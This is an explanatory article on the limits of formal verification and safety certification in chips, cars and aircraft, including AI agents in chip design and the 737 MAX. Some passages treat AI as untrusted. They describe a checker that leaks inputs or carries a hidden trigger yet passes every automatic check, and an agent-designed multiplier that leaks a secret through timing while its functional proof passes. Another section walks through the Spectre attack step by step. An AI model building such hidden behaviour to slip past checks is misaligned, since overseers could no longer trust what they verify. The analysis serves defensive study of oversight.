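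Philipp applied the same idea to 492 altered programs, and verification rejected 396 of them. Most of the alterations that passed were harmless, but some drew attention to the unverified code that prints a checker's verdict. Hickey proposes automating both such tests and a proof that at least one real input satisfies the specification's assumptions, since a theorem that applies to no inputs is worthless.

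These methods are much less useful against harmful behaviour that the specification does not forbid. The specification for one of Philipp's checkers requires only that it never accept a false proof. A checker that also sent a copy of every input to an outsider would meet that requirement, and so would one that rejected valid proofs whenever a secret signal appeared. Philipp did not build either, but concludes that both would pass every automatic check. A person reviewing the specification would have to notice that it does not forbid them.

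## Where do formal checks stop in the design of a chip?

A mistake in a chip's circuits is in every copy the factory has made, whereas a software company can send out a corrected program overnight. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of bringing a leading-edge chip to market at well over $400 million and says that estimates often attribute more than half of a project's spending to verification. Some of the verification money pays for proofs, and the rest for tests and expert review.

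### From document to chip

Engineers begin with an architecture document. For a processor, it includes the instruction set, which lists the instructions programs may use and what each does to the processor's registers (small stores of bits) and memory. They then write register-transfer code, which specifies what every register will hold after the next tick of the clock. A synthesis tool turns this code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other tools produce the layout, a drawing of every transistor and wire. Sending the layout to the factory is called tape-out. The finished chip also runs firmware. In many processors this includes microcode, small built-in programs that carry out the more complicated instructions.

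| Stage | Main checks | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture document | Expert review | Judgement |
| Register-transfer code | Simulation; property checking of some blocks | Measurement; proof of the chosen properties |
| Netlist | Equivalence checking; timing analysis | Proof; calculation from measured delays |
| Layout | Factory's drawing rules; comparison with the netlist | Proof that the drawing obeys the rules and matches |
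| Silicon | Running programs on the first chips | Measurement |
| Firmware | Testing; occasionally proof | Mostly measurement |

Simulation runs the register-transfer code on ordinary computers and compares the results with a reference model. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009) that a simulation of the full Core i7 chip ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the chip itself ran at 2.66 billion. At that rate, simulating one second of the chip's work would take 28 to 42 years. Before tape-out, a large server farm simulated no more than a few minutes of the chip's running time in total. Simulation can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs to a single instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers.

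Timing analysis adds up the delays along the paths between registers to confirm that signals arrive before the next clock tick. At 2.66 GHz, signals have about 376 picoseconds. The tool can check every path, but the delays come from models of the factory's transistors. The layout rules, such as the minimum gap between two wires, also reflect the factory's experience. Because these models are imperfect, Intel typically spent 9 to 12 months after tape-out testing and correcting real chips.

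Proofs about firmware need a model of the processor it runs on. *Microcode Verification* describes proofs about microcode that use an abstract model of the hardware. These proofs apply to the real processor only as far as someone has proved that the model matches the design.

### Equivalence checking

Equivalence checking confirms that the netlist does the same thing as the register-transfer code. Suppose the code sets the output to *a* if *s* is 1, and to *b* otherwise. The synthesis tool builds this from an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1, and three NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. One gate combines *s* with *a*, another combines the inverted *s* with *b*, and the third combines their outputs. The table also shows what happens if the tool leaves out the inverter.

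| *s* | *a* | *b* | Code | Correct netlist | Inverter missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For larger circuits, the tool uses a solver to search for an input that makes the two outputs differ. The solver either returns such an input or proves equivalence, and it can back the proof with a certificate.

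The method scales to large designs because the tool can usually match each register in the code with one in the netlist. It then compares only the logic that feeds each pair, so a design with a million registers becomes a million small problems. If both versions start in the same state and every pair always receives the same next value, the two versions will always agree.

But equivalence checking can't show that the code was right. If the engineer meant to select *b* when *s* is 1, the netlist will reproduce the mistake.

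### Why property checking runs out of capacity

Property checking tests the code against a statement about how it should behave, such as "two devices never control the bus at once". The tool has to determine which states the circuit can reach, because there is no second design to match register by register.

Suppose a counter can hold any number from 0 to 7, but it starts at 0, counts up, and returns to 0 after 5. An engineer wants to prove that it never reaches 7. The tool could try to show that no single step leads from an allowed state to 7, but this fails because 6 is an allowed state and the step from 6 leads to 7. The counter never reaches 6 either, but the tool has to prove that too. The engineer can help by supplying a stronger statement, that the counter never exceeds 5. This is true at the start and every step preserves it, so it is an invariant, and the original property follows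 from it.

A circuit with 300 one-bit registers has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of values, and a major part of a processor can have hundreds of thousands of registers. Tools represent sets of states with formulas instead of listing them, but the formulas can also become too large. Engineers therefore check single blocks and write invariants by hand. Kaivola and colleagues needed an invariant with about 800 components, and call finding invariants "something of a black art". Checking a block alone also requires assumptions about the signals it will receive from the rest of the chip.

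### Intel's execution cluster

Kaivola and colleagues applied proof to a far larger component than usual, the Core i7's execution cluster. It does the calculations for more than 2,700 micro-instructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks its instructions. Intel still used simulation to find early mistakes, but it dropped the usual random tests and made formal verification the main check before sending the design to be manufactured.

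The team used symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on variables instead of 0s and 1s. If the inputs to an AND gate are *a* and *b*, its output is the expression "*a* and *b*", which is correct whatever their values. One run can therefore cover every possible input. Signals that don't matter to the calculation carry an X, meaning "unknown", which keeps the expressions small. Most micro-instructions needed only one run, but the team had to split multiplication and division into stages.

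The work took about 20 person-years, with a team about the size of one that would have relied on testing. Three bugs reached the first chips, the lowest number for any cluster in the design:

- The cluster signalled an event incorrectly when one unit passed negative infinity to another. The specification had marked this condition as "don't care", which means that any behaviour is acceptable.
- When two threads (programs sharing a core) each sent out a setting at the same moment, the cluster could store one thread's value for both. The team had not finished verifying that logic before tape-out.
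- The cluster reported the wrong kind of memory fault. It had correctly followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol itself was wrong.

Simulation of the full chip caught two more bugs that the proofs had missed. In one case, the circuit and its specification both reused material from an earlier processor, and neither included an intended change, so they matched and the proof succeeded. Of the five bugs, three involved a wrong specification and two involved unfinished verification.

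The proofs also relied on assumptions about signals from other clusters. The team automatically turned these assumptions into monitors that ran during full-chip simulation, and the monitors were very useful for finding incorrect assumptions. Part of the evidence that the cluster fitted the rest of the processor therefore still came from simulation rather than proof.

A "don't care" can also hide a security fault. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) describes an operation that uses only the lower eight bits of a 16-bit output. The circuit leaves the upper eight idle to save power, so they may still hold part of a number from the previous operation. The functional proof passes because the specification allows any value in those bits.

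Bar Kama and Kaivola looked for such leaks in a later Intel execution cluster by checking whether each output expression contained any unknown other than the operation's own inputs. This test doesn't require a specification of the correct output. Of about 2,000 micro-operations, 2.2 per cent failed, and the failures exposed several real faults that no other method had detected. Intel dealt with them before the product was finished.

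### Spectre

Spectre exposed a similar omission in the definition of the instruction set. To avoid waiting for slow memory, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work on that path. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores its registers, so designers had assumed wrong guesses did not affect security. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) showed that these guesses leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data.

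Their simplest example attacks a program that checks whether a requested position lies within a list before it reads the item there:

1. The attacker requests valid positions until the processor learns to guess that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position beyond the end of the list, where there is a secret byte, say 75. While waiting for the list's length to arrive from memory, the processor guesses as before and reads the secret.
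3. Still on the guessed path, the program multiplies 75 by 256 and reads location 19,200 of a second list. The processor copies the data there into its cache.
4. The processor discovers its mistake and discards the results, but the copy stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible locations. Location 19,200 responds fastest, so the secret is 75.

By repeating such attacks, Kocher and colleagues read the entire memory of a victim program. They confirmed that Intel and AMD processors were vulnerable, as were several Samsung and Qualcomm processors used in phones.

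A processor can leak in this way while meeting its instruction-set definition. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) formally defines compliance for simple processors that finish at most one instruction per clock cycle. Each time an instruction finishes, the registers and memory must match the next state that the instruction set prescribes, and they must not change at any other time. Compliance does not depend on the number of cycles between those states or on the contents of the cache.

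Reineke describes a small processor that divides in one cycle when the divisor is 0 or 1 and in 32 cycles otherwise. The processor can comply perfectly with its instruction set, yet anyone who times a division by a secret number learns whether that number is one of those two values.

Kocher and colleagues called for instruction sets to specify what information a processor may leak, and researchers are now developing leakage contracts to do this. For Reineke's processor, the contract could state that every division reveals its divisor, so programmers would know not to divide by a secret. The hardware designer would have to show that if an attacker can tell two runs apart, the runs also differ in the information the contract lists as leaked. This requirement is a hyperproperty, like noninterference.

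The contract can be wrong too. *Granite* (2026) gives the example of HACL\*, a cryptographic library whose developers assume that multiplication always takes the same time, although it doesn't on some ARM and i386 processors. Commercial designs are usually secret, so outside researchers mostly study open ones.

### How often the first chips work

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, and Wilson Research Group have surveyed engineers since 2007. One question is about first-silicon success, which means a chip's first manufactured version is good enough for production. If it isn't, the company has to correct the design and manufacture the chip again, which is called a respin.

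| Survey | First-silicon success | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2020 | 30–33%, except 26% in 2018 | Varied |
| 2022 | 24% | 980 |
| 2024 | 14.4% | 597 |
| 2026 | 5% | 604 |

The figures up to 2020 come from Siemens EDA's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, and those for 2022 from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*. The 2022 and 2026 totals include people who work on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture. According to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 320 of the 604 people worked on other types of chip. The 5 per cent refers to this group, so it represents about 16 people. If the 320 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 2.4 percentage points, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the fall since 2024.

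But the participants are not a random sample. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* says that recruitment moved from industry lists to a commercial sample provider in 2024, and warns against exact comparisons with earlier years. However, Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes using industry lists that year. A change in recruitment in 2024 can't explain the whole decline, since the rate had already fallen to 24 per cent in 2022.

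Siemens wrote the survey questions and analysed the answers. It excluded its customer list from the 2024 sample to reduce bias, but it has a commercial interest in the survey showing bad results. *Redefining Static and Formal Verification* uses the low success rate to introduce the company's own tools.

Faulty logic was the leading cause of respins in 2022, followed by problems with analogue circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. Logic faults remained a major cause in 2026, and participants also blamed firmware, safety and security. Foster, the chief verification scientist at Siemens, wrote of the 2022 results that engineers often complain of changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications. A Synopsys executive says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins.

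Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that its survey does not show that AI acceleration, security requirements or any other single factor caused the decline. The survey also can't show how well proofs work, because participants used many different methods. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* suggests that more failures now arise where separately verified parts meet. Even when a block is correct and its formal properties pass, the product can fail under real operating conditions. This is plausible, and the Core i7's faulty memory protocol is an example, but the survey supports it only indirectly.

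### What AI tools now do

Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8 per cent of the 604 participants used AI in verification beyond trials, but only 9.0 per cent had integrated it broadly. The main uses were finding the causes of bugs, writing tests and analysing which behaviours the tests covered. The survey counted older machine-learning and optimization methods as AI, so these figures don't measure the use of language models alone.

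Some agents now carry out most of the design flow. Krishna and colleagues gave their agent a 219-word description of a simple processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. They also supplied manuals and Spike, a program that simulates how a RISC-V processor should behave. In 12 hours, the agent wrote the register-transfer code and tests, corrected the design and produced a layout. In one test program, the processor's third register write differed from Spike's, and the agent traced the fault to an instruction that the processor should have discarded after a jump.

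The layout ran at 1.48 GHz in the design tools, short of the 1.6 GHz target, and Krishna and colleagues do not report manufacturing it. They found that the document had to be extremely precise. Without a limit on the average number of clock cycles per instruction, for example, the agent sometimes designed a much slower processor. They expect experienced architects to remain essential. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) reports that a later version designed an AI accelerator in about 80 hours. It also acknowledges the criticism that the models used in the first experiment may have seen public RISC-V designs in training.

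Other projects divide the work similarly. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents wrote and verified the code, while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) describes agents that design analogue circuits and run the layout checks. People supply the specification and acceptance criteria, and inspect images of the layout at agreed milestones.

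Agents are also starting to write the formal properties that checkers test. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes tools that generate these properties from plain-language specifications, while conventional simulators and formal tools make the final check. A person still has to compare the properties with the specification, because a model that writes both the circuit and the properties could misread the specification the same way both times.

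Simulation against Spike would be weak protection if the agent were hostile. If it designed a multiplier that gave a wrong answer for only one pair of 32-bit numbers, random testing at a million pairs a second would take about 585,000 years on average to find that pair. Trying to prove the multiplier correct for every pair would expose the fault, and equivalence checking could then confirm that the netlist matched the verified code. But if the multiplier always gave the right answer and took one extra cycle whenever a secret bit was 1, the functional proof would still pass. Catching that would require a leakage contract that forbids the timing difference and a check that the hardware obeys the contract.

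## How do car and aircraft safety standards divide a requirement?

Even a chip with a flawless proof can overheat, lose power or receive a false reading from a sensor, so car and aircraft engineers assume that parts will sometimes fail. To prevent the most dangerous accidents, they often give two parts the same job, so that harm follows only if both fail. Safety standards then specify how much evidence each part needs and what the engineers must show about the pair.

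### Rating a hazard

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electronic systems in cars. Engineers who follow it list the ways a malfunction could cause harm and score each one for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3). Exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. A high controllability score means people would have little chance of avoiding the harm. If none of the scores is 0, their total gives the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Favaro and Piovesan (2011), in *Experience with ISO 26262 ASIL Decomposition*, describe this level as expressing how critical a function is. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

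Suppose a fault could make a car's automatic emergency braking engage at full force on a clear motorway. A lorry close behind could hit the car and kill the people inside, so the severity score is 3. Cars often travel on fast roads with traffic behind them, so the exposure score is 4. The lorry driver has almost no time to react, so the controllability score is 3. The scores total 10, which makes preventing unintended braking a level D safety goal.

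These scores are judgements. A team that expected most following drivers to stop in time might score controllability at 2, which would lower the goal to level C and reduce the evidence required.

### Splitting the braking requirement

Developing all the camera software in such a system to level D would be very expensive. The standard lets engineers split the requirement between two independent elements if each could meet it alone. For example, the driver-assistance computer might request hard braking only when its camera detects an obstacle, and a separate monitor in the brake controller might pass on the request only when a radar also detects one. A fault in only one element could no longer make the car brake, so each element can carry a level B requirement. Engineers write this as B(D) to record that it came from a level D requirement.

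If levels A to D count as 1 to 4, and quality management counts as 0, the levels after a split must add up to the original. Level D can therefore become B and B, C and A, or D and quality management. This rule is a convention and isn't calculated from measured failure rates. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), which draws on experience of developing the standard, explains that splitting concerns systematic faults, such as design mistakes, and was not meant to relax the requirements for random hardware failures. The paper adds that companies have sometimes applied the method in ways that don't fit the standard's intent.

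The split also makes the car more likely to miss a real obstacle, because it brakes only when both elements agree and a fault in either can prevent that. If each element misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, the car misses about two in 1,000. The engineers have to assess failure to brake as a separate hazard, although they may rate it lower because the driver can still press the pedal.

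To justify the split, engineers must show that the elements are sufficiently independent. If they can't, both requirements go back to the original level, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). The evidence comes from a dependent failure analysis, which looks for cascading failures and common causes. In a cascading failure, one element's fault causes the other to fail, for instance when the camera software overwrites the monitor's memory. A common cause can make both elements fail, such as a compiler bug, a requirement that both teams misread, or a voltage surge in a shared power supply. The engineers have to rule out each possibility or add a protection against it, such as separate power regulators.

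The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, warns that verbal statements are not enough. It calls for written safety analyses, reviews and audits, with more independent assessors at the higher levels. Joining the two elements also remains a level D task under the standard, so splitting the requirement does not relax the integration work.

### What a small shared cause costs

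The value of a second channel depends heavily on this independence. Like the hospital's two barriers, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together only once in a million if they are independent. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from causes that disable both. The chance that both fail is

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 5 in 100,000, roughly 50 times the figure for independent failures. Almost all of it comes from the first term, the shared failures.

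| Share of each channel's failures with a common cause | Demands on which both channels fail, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 2 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 20% | 201 |

With a 5 per cent common share, adding a third channel would reduce failures only from 51 to 50 per million if the shared causes disabled it too. Making each channel ten times more reliable would reduce the combined failures about tenfold, compared with a hundredfold if the channels were independent. To stay within a factor of two of the independent figure, the engineers would have to keep the common share to one failure in 1,000. Shared-cause failures would then occur about once in every million demands, so ordinary testing could easily miss them.

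### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Independence is especially hard to establish in software because copies of a program contain the same mistakes. One possible remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

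Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs. Two programs, one from each university, failed together 325 times, although only about two joint failures would be expected by chance from their separate failure rates.

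For comparison with the two channels above, a single program in the published counts failed on average on about 700 inputs in a million, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. About 2 per cent of a program's failures therefore coincided with a given partner's, which is some 36 times what would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Some students had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the computers used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot that the angle between them can be 0 as well as 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both matters. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

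Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the experiment. They objected that it used students, an informal development process and a problem that took as few as 327 lines to program, and that it included too little testing. In a study of their own with six programs, they had removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. They thought a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults in the 1986 programs.

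*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that the critics had also used students and had never tested whether failures were independent. Counting identical faults isn't enough, because different faults can make programs fail on the same input. The critics' 64-page specification had also dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. According to Knight and Leveson, a NASA-led study with 20 programs, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, later rejected independence as well.

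The critics pointed out that two programs can fail together without giving the same wrong answer, and this objection is stronger for emergency braking. If the system does nothing when the programs disagree, and doing nothing is safe, many joint failures are harmless. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls used two programs and disconnected when they disagreed. But disconnecting doesn't help a system that has to keep working, such as the flight controls themselves.

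Voting still reduced failures in the experiment. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a typical single program, but they would have failed on only about one if the programs had failed independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates the most critical systems need.

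Cost used to discourage N-version programming too, since writing three versions of a program costs about three times as much as writing one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun trying it again because language models can write extra versions cheaply. But if the same model writes all the versions, they may share its misunderstandings, as Philipp's agents might.

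### From an aircraft's requirements to its code

Aircraft engineers also begin with hazards. They sort failures into categories from "catastrophic" to "no effect", and the category determines how rigorously they must develop the software involved. Level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E covers software that cannot affect safety.

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains why the usual target for a catastrophic failure is less than one in a billion flight hours. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If each aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each of these must occur less than once in a billion hours for fewer than one to be expected across the fleet. One aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours,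 so no manufacturer can demonstrate the rate by testing.

Under DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, engineers have to provide evidence that the software is correct. They turn the aircraft's requirements into requirements for each system, then into high-level software requirements, a detailed design and code. They have to trace every requirement to the code and tests that cover it, and all the code back to a requirement.

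At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision affects the result. Suppose the program lowers a flap only if the aircraft is slow and the pilot has moved the lever. The tests must include a case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the first is true, and one in which only the second is true. Engineers write the tests from the requirements, but measure which parts of the code the tests run. Code that no test reaches may be unnecessary, or it may do something that nobody required.

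Programmers sometimes need a rule that no system requirement mentions. They might decide, for example, that if an altitude reading arrives late, the program should reuse the previous one. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and it must be sent to the people assessing the aircraft's safety. Reusing an old altitude may be harmless on a cockpit display but fatal in an automatic landing, and the programmer may not know which system will receive the value.

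This is a sensible way to stop decisions about the specification from going unnoticed inside a subtask. But it works only if someone recognises that a decision is new and the safety engineers understand its consequences.

Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. Companies keep most of their data private, so his conclusion is a judgement about the incidents that became public. It suggests that DO-178B, the version of the standard then in force, was good at making code match its requirements but less good at ensuring the requirements were right. DO-178C kept most of DO-178B and added supplements on newer techniques, including formal proof.

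To explain why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures, Rushby also proposes estimating the chance that the software has no dangerous flaw, judged against what the requirements should have been. The chance of failure is then at most the chance that the software is flawed multiplied by the chance that flawed software fails. Given the incidents on record, he doubts that even level A software achieves a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours, and thinks the real rate may be 100 times higher or more.

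### Why regulators certify the whole aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies complete aircraft and engines, but doesn't certify their software separately. Manufacturers can reuse some evidence about a component, such as an operating system, in a later aircraft. But they can't get the component approved on its own, because regulators have learned from experience that many dangers come from unexpected interactions between systems. Rushby cites an aircraft whose sensors falsely indicated during take-off that the thrust reversers had unlatched. In response, another system retracted the slats, which are on the front of the wings and help an aircraft fly at low speed.

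Under this policy, the regulator could see every interaction, but someone still has to look for them. Aircraft systems are now so interconnected that Rushby doubts anyone can examine all the possibilities effectively. He proposes frameworks that let parts interact only in specified ways, so that engineers can reason about the whole from the parts. The engineers would still have to specify the right properties.

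### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). Both involved MCAS, a software function that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, the software pushed it down, as its requirements specified.

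A panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reviewed the aircraft's approval. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concludes that nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Boeing had spread its analyses over several documents and reused parts of them from the previous 737 without enough checking.

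The safety assessment also fell behind the design. Boeing originally intended MCAS on the 737 MAX for high-speed turns, but extended it to low speeds after flight tests revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall. Its engineers considered high speed the critical case and did not update the assessment. They had assessed revision C of the software requirements, but the approved aircraft used revision E.

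Boeing relied on the pilots to correct any MCAS error. It assumed they would take one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The panel found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind these times, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer delays. Boeing also assumed that the crew would fully correct the stabiliser after each activation, so it treated repeated activations as no worse than one.

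A faulty sensor also set off other cockpit warnings, which could distract the pilots from the stabiliser. Boeing's analysis of MCAS did not adequately account for these warnings. Its separate analysis of sensor failures covered only the worst case, in which one sensor failed completely and the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it left the analysis unchanged when it added MCAS. As a result, neither analysis covered how a crew would cope when one bad sensor triggered both MCAS and the warnings.

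In ISO 26262 terms, the pilots were the second channel. The two channels were not independent, because the sensor fault that made MCAS push the nose down also made it harder for the crew to respond. Boeing had also removed the description of MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the FAA group that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

The FAA was poorly placed to assess MCAS as a whole. Boeing's submissions did not clearly show what MCAS could do, and the FAA delegated approval of key safety documents to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. An FAA office of 45 people oversaw the roughly 1,500 who worked in that part of Boeing. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It relied on preliminary accident reports and did not set out to determine the causes of the crashes, but its evidence about the missing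 assessments came from Boeing's records.

The FAA (2022) later listed MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser among the safety issues. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, the required changes included new flight control software to stop MCAS activating by mistake and an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree.

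### When nothing is broken

A car can also brake dangerously when every part is working as designed. A camera might detect a bridge's shadow as an obstacle, and a radar might detect the bridge's steel as one. If both did so at once, the two-element design would brake on a clear road. ISO 26262 covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour (ISO, 2011), so it does not cover this case.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, fills much of the gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which includes the limits of sensors and algorithms as well as foreseeable misuse by drivers. Engineers look for conditions that could cause dangerous behaviour, then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. They also test it widely to find dangerous situations they had not thought of. In the braking example, they might add a map of steel bridges or test whether the camera and radar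 misjudge the same bridges. But they cannot list every situation on the road, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Machine learning makes the older methods harder to apply. Engineers can't trace the requirement "recognise a pedestrian" to particular numbers in a neural network, and tests that run every line of its code reveal little about what it has learned. The training data also acts as part of the specification, so a network trained on few examples of wheelchair users may fail to recognise them even if its code has no bugs.

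Standards for AI in cars and aircraft are newer and less settled. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 on AI safety in December 2024. It extends the existing approach to cover training data and monitoring after release, but it is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. For aircraft, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint process for machine learning. The European Union's aviation regulator published guidance in 2024 and began consulting on more detailed proposals in November 2025.

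One existing option is to give the learned part no safety credit and put a conventional level D monitor around it. This works well when the monitor can apply a simple limit, such as a maximum steering angle. For emergency braking, the monitor would have to decide whether there is really an obstacle ahead, which is the problem the engineers wanted the neural network to solve.

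## Do system failures come mainly from requirements and integration?

Rushby concluded that flight software fails because of faulty requirements, and hardly ever because of programming errors. If that were true of systems in general, an untrusted AI could return a valid certificate for every subtask and most of the danger would remain. Researchers have classified failures by cause in spacecraft, industrial controls, cloud services and teams of AI agents. They attribute between about an eighth and more than half of the failures to requirements and interfaces, depending on which failures they examined and how they classified them.

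### Spacecraft software

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied software errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz traced each one from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, and then to the weakness in the project that made the mistake more likely.

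In about half of the safety-related faults, a function was present but behaved incorrectly. In others, the program omitted a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were reasonable, or used a wrong value for a limit. The rest were interface faults, in which the software interacted incorrectly with another component. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, such as systems engineers, and rarely from confusion within a team. The main human cause of the other faults was failure to recognise or understand the requirements. In nearly half of the safety-related faults with that cause, a requirement was missing.

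Certification can catch a misunderstood requirement but not a missing one. Suppose a heater is required to switch off at 40 degrees, and a programmer misreads this as 50. A checker with the correct temperature in its specification will reject the program. If nobody realised that the heater had to switch off at all, the specification will omit this requirement and the checker won't test for it. Proofs could therefore have caught some of the errors that Lutz traced to requirements, provided that whoever wrote the formal specification understood the requirements better than the programmers did.

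A later study by Lutz and Mikulski, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, found a much smaller role for requirements. They read 326 reports of unexpected behaviour during testing of the software for NASA's two Mars Exploration Rovers, and the 189 most critical reports from seven spacecraft already in flight. Only 65 of the test reports (20 per cent) and 25 of the flight reports (13 per cent) revealed a new requirement or a misunderstanding of an existing one. In 27 of those 65 test reports, the software was right and the testers were mistaken. One tester, for example, expected a component to reject commands sent while it was off, but it was supposed to carry them out after restarting.

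The two studies counted different things. Lutz looked at safety-related errors and asked what mistake had led to each. Lutz and Mikulski looked at any surprising behaviour and asked whether investigating it had taught the engineers something about the requirements. If a programmer misread a clear requirement, the resulting error would count in the first study but probably not in the second.

### Industrial control systems

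Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the percentage of incidents whose primary cause arose at each stage of a system's life. The numbers in the last column are calculated from those percentages.

| Stage | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
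| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Specification is the largest group, but it is less than half of the total. The second row also matters for certificates, since a later change can leave an old proof out of date.

Even if HSE had chosen its 34 incidents at random, the true share for specification could be anywhere from about 29 to 61 per cent. HSE almost certainly did not choose them at random, because it wrote *Out of control* (2003) to raise awareness of why control systems fail, using cases in which people could have prevented obvious defects. This suits teaching, but it probably favours incidents with a clear early mistake. The 2003 edition also kept the analysis from the first edition (1995) unchanged.

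### Cloud services that each worked as designed

Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, looked for failures in which every system met its own specification and the problem lay in how the systems interacted. They read 55 public reports of incidents at Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud services and classified 11 (20 per cent) this way. These 11 lasted between 10 minutes and 19 hours, and eight also disrupted other services.

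In one of the Google incidents, the same value had different meanings in two systems. A monitor that was no longer registered reported that the company's User-ID system was using no resources. The system that sets each service's share of computing resources treated this zero as the expected load and reduced the User-ID system's share. The User-ID system then failed, and the outage spread to services such as YouTube and Gmail.

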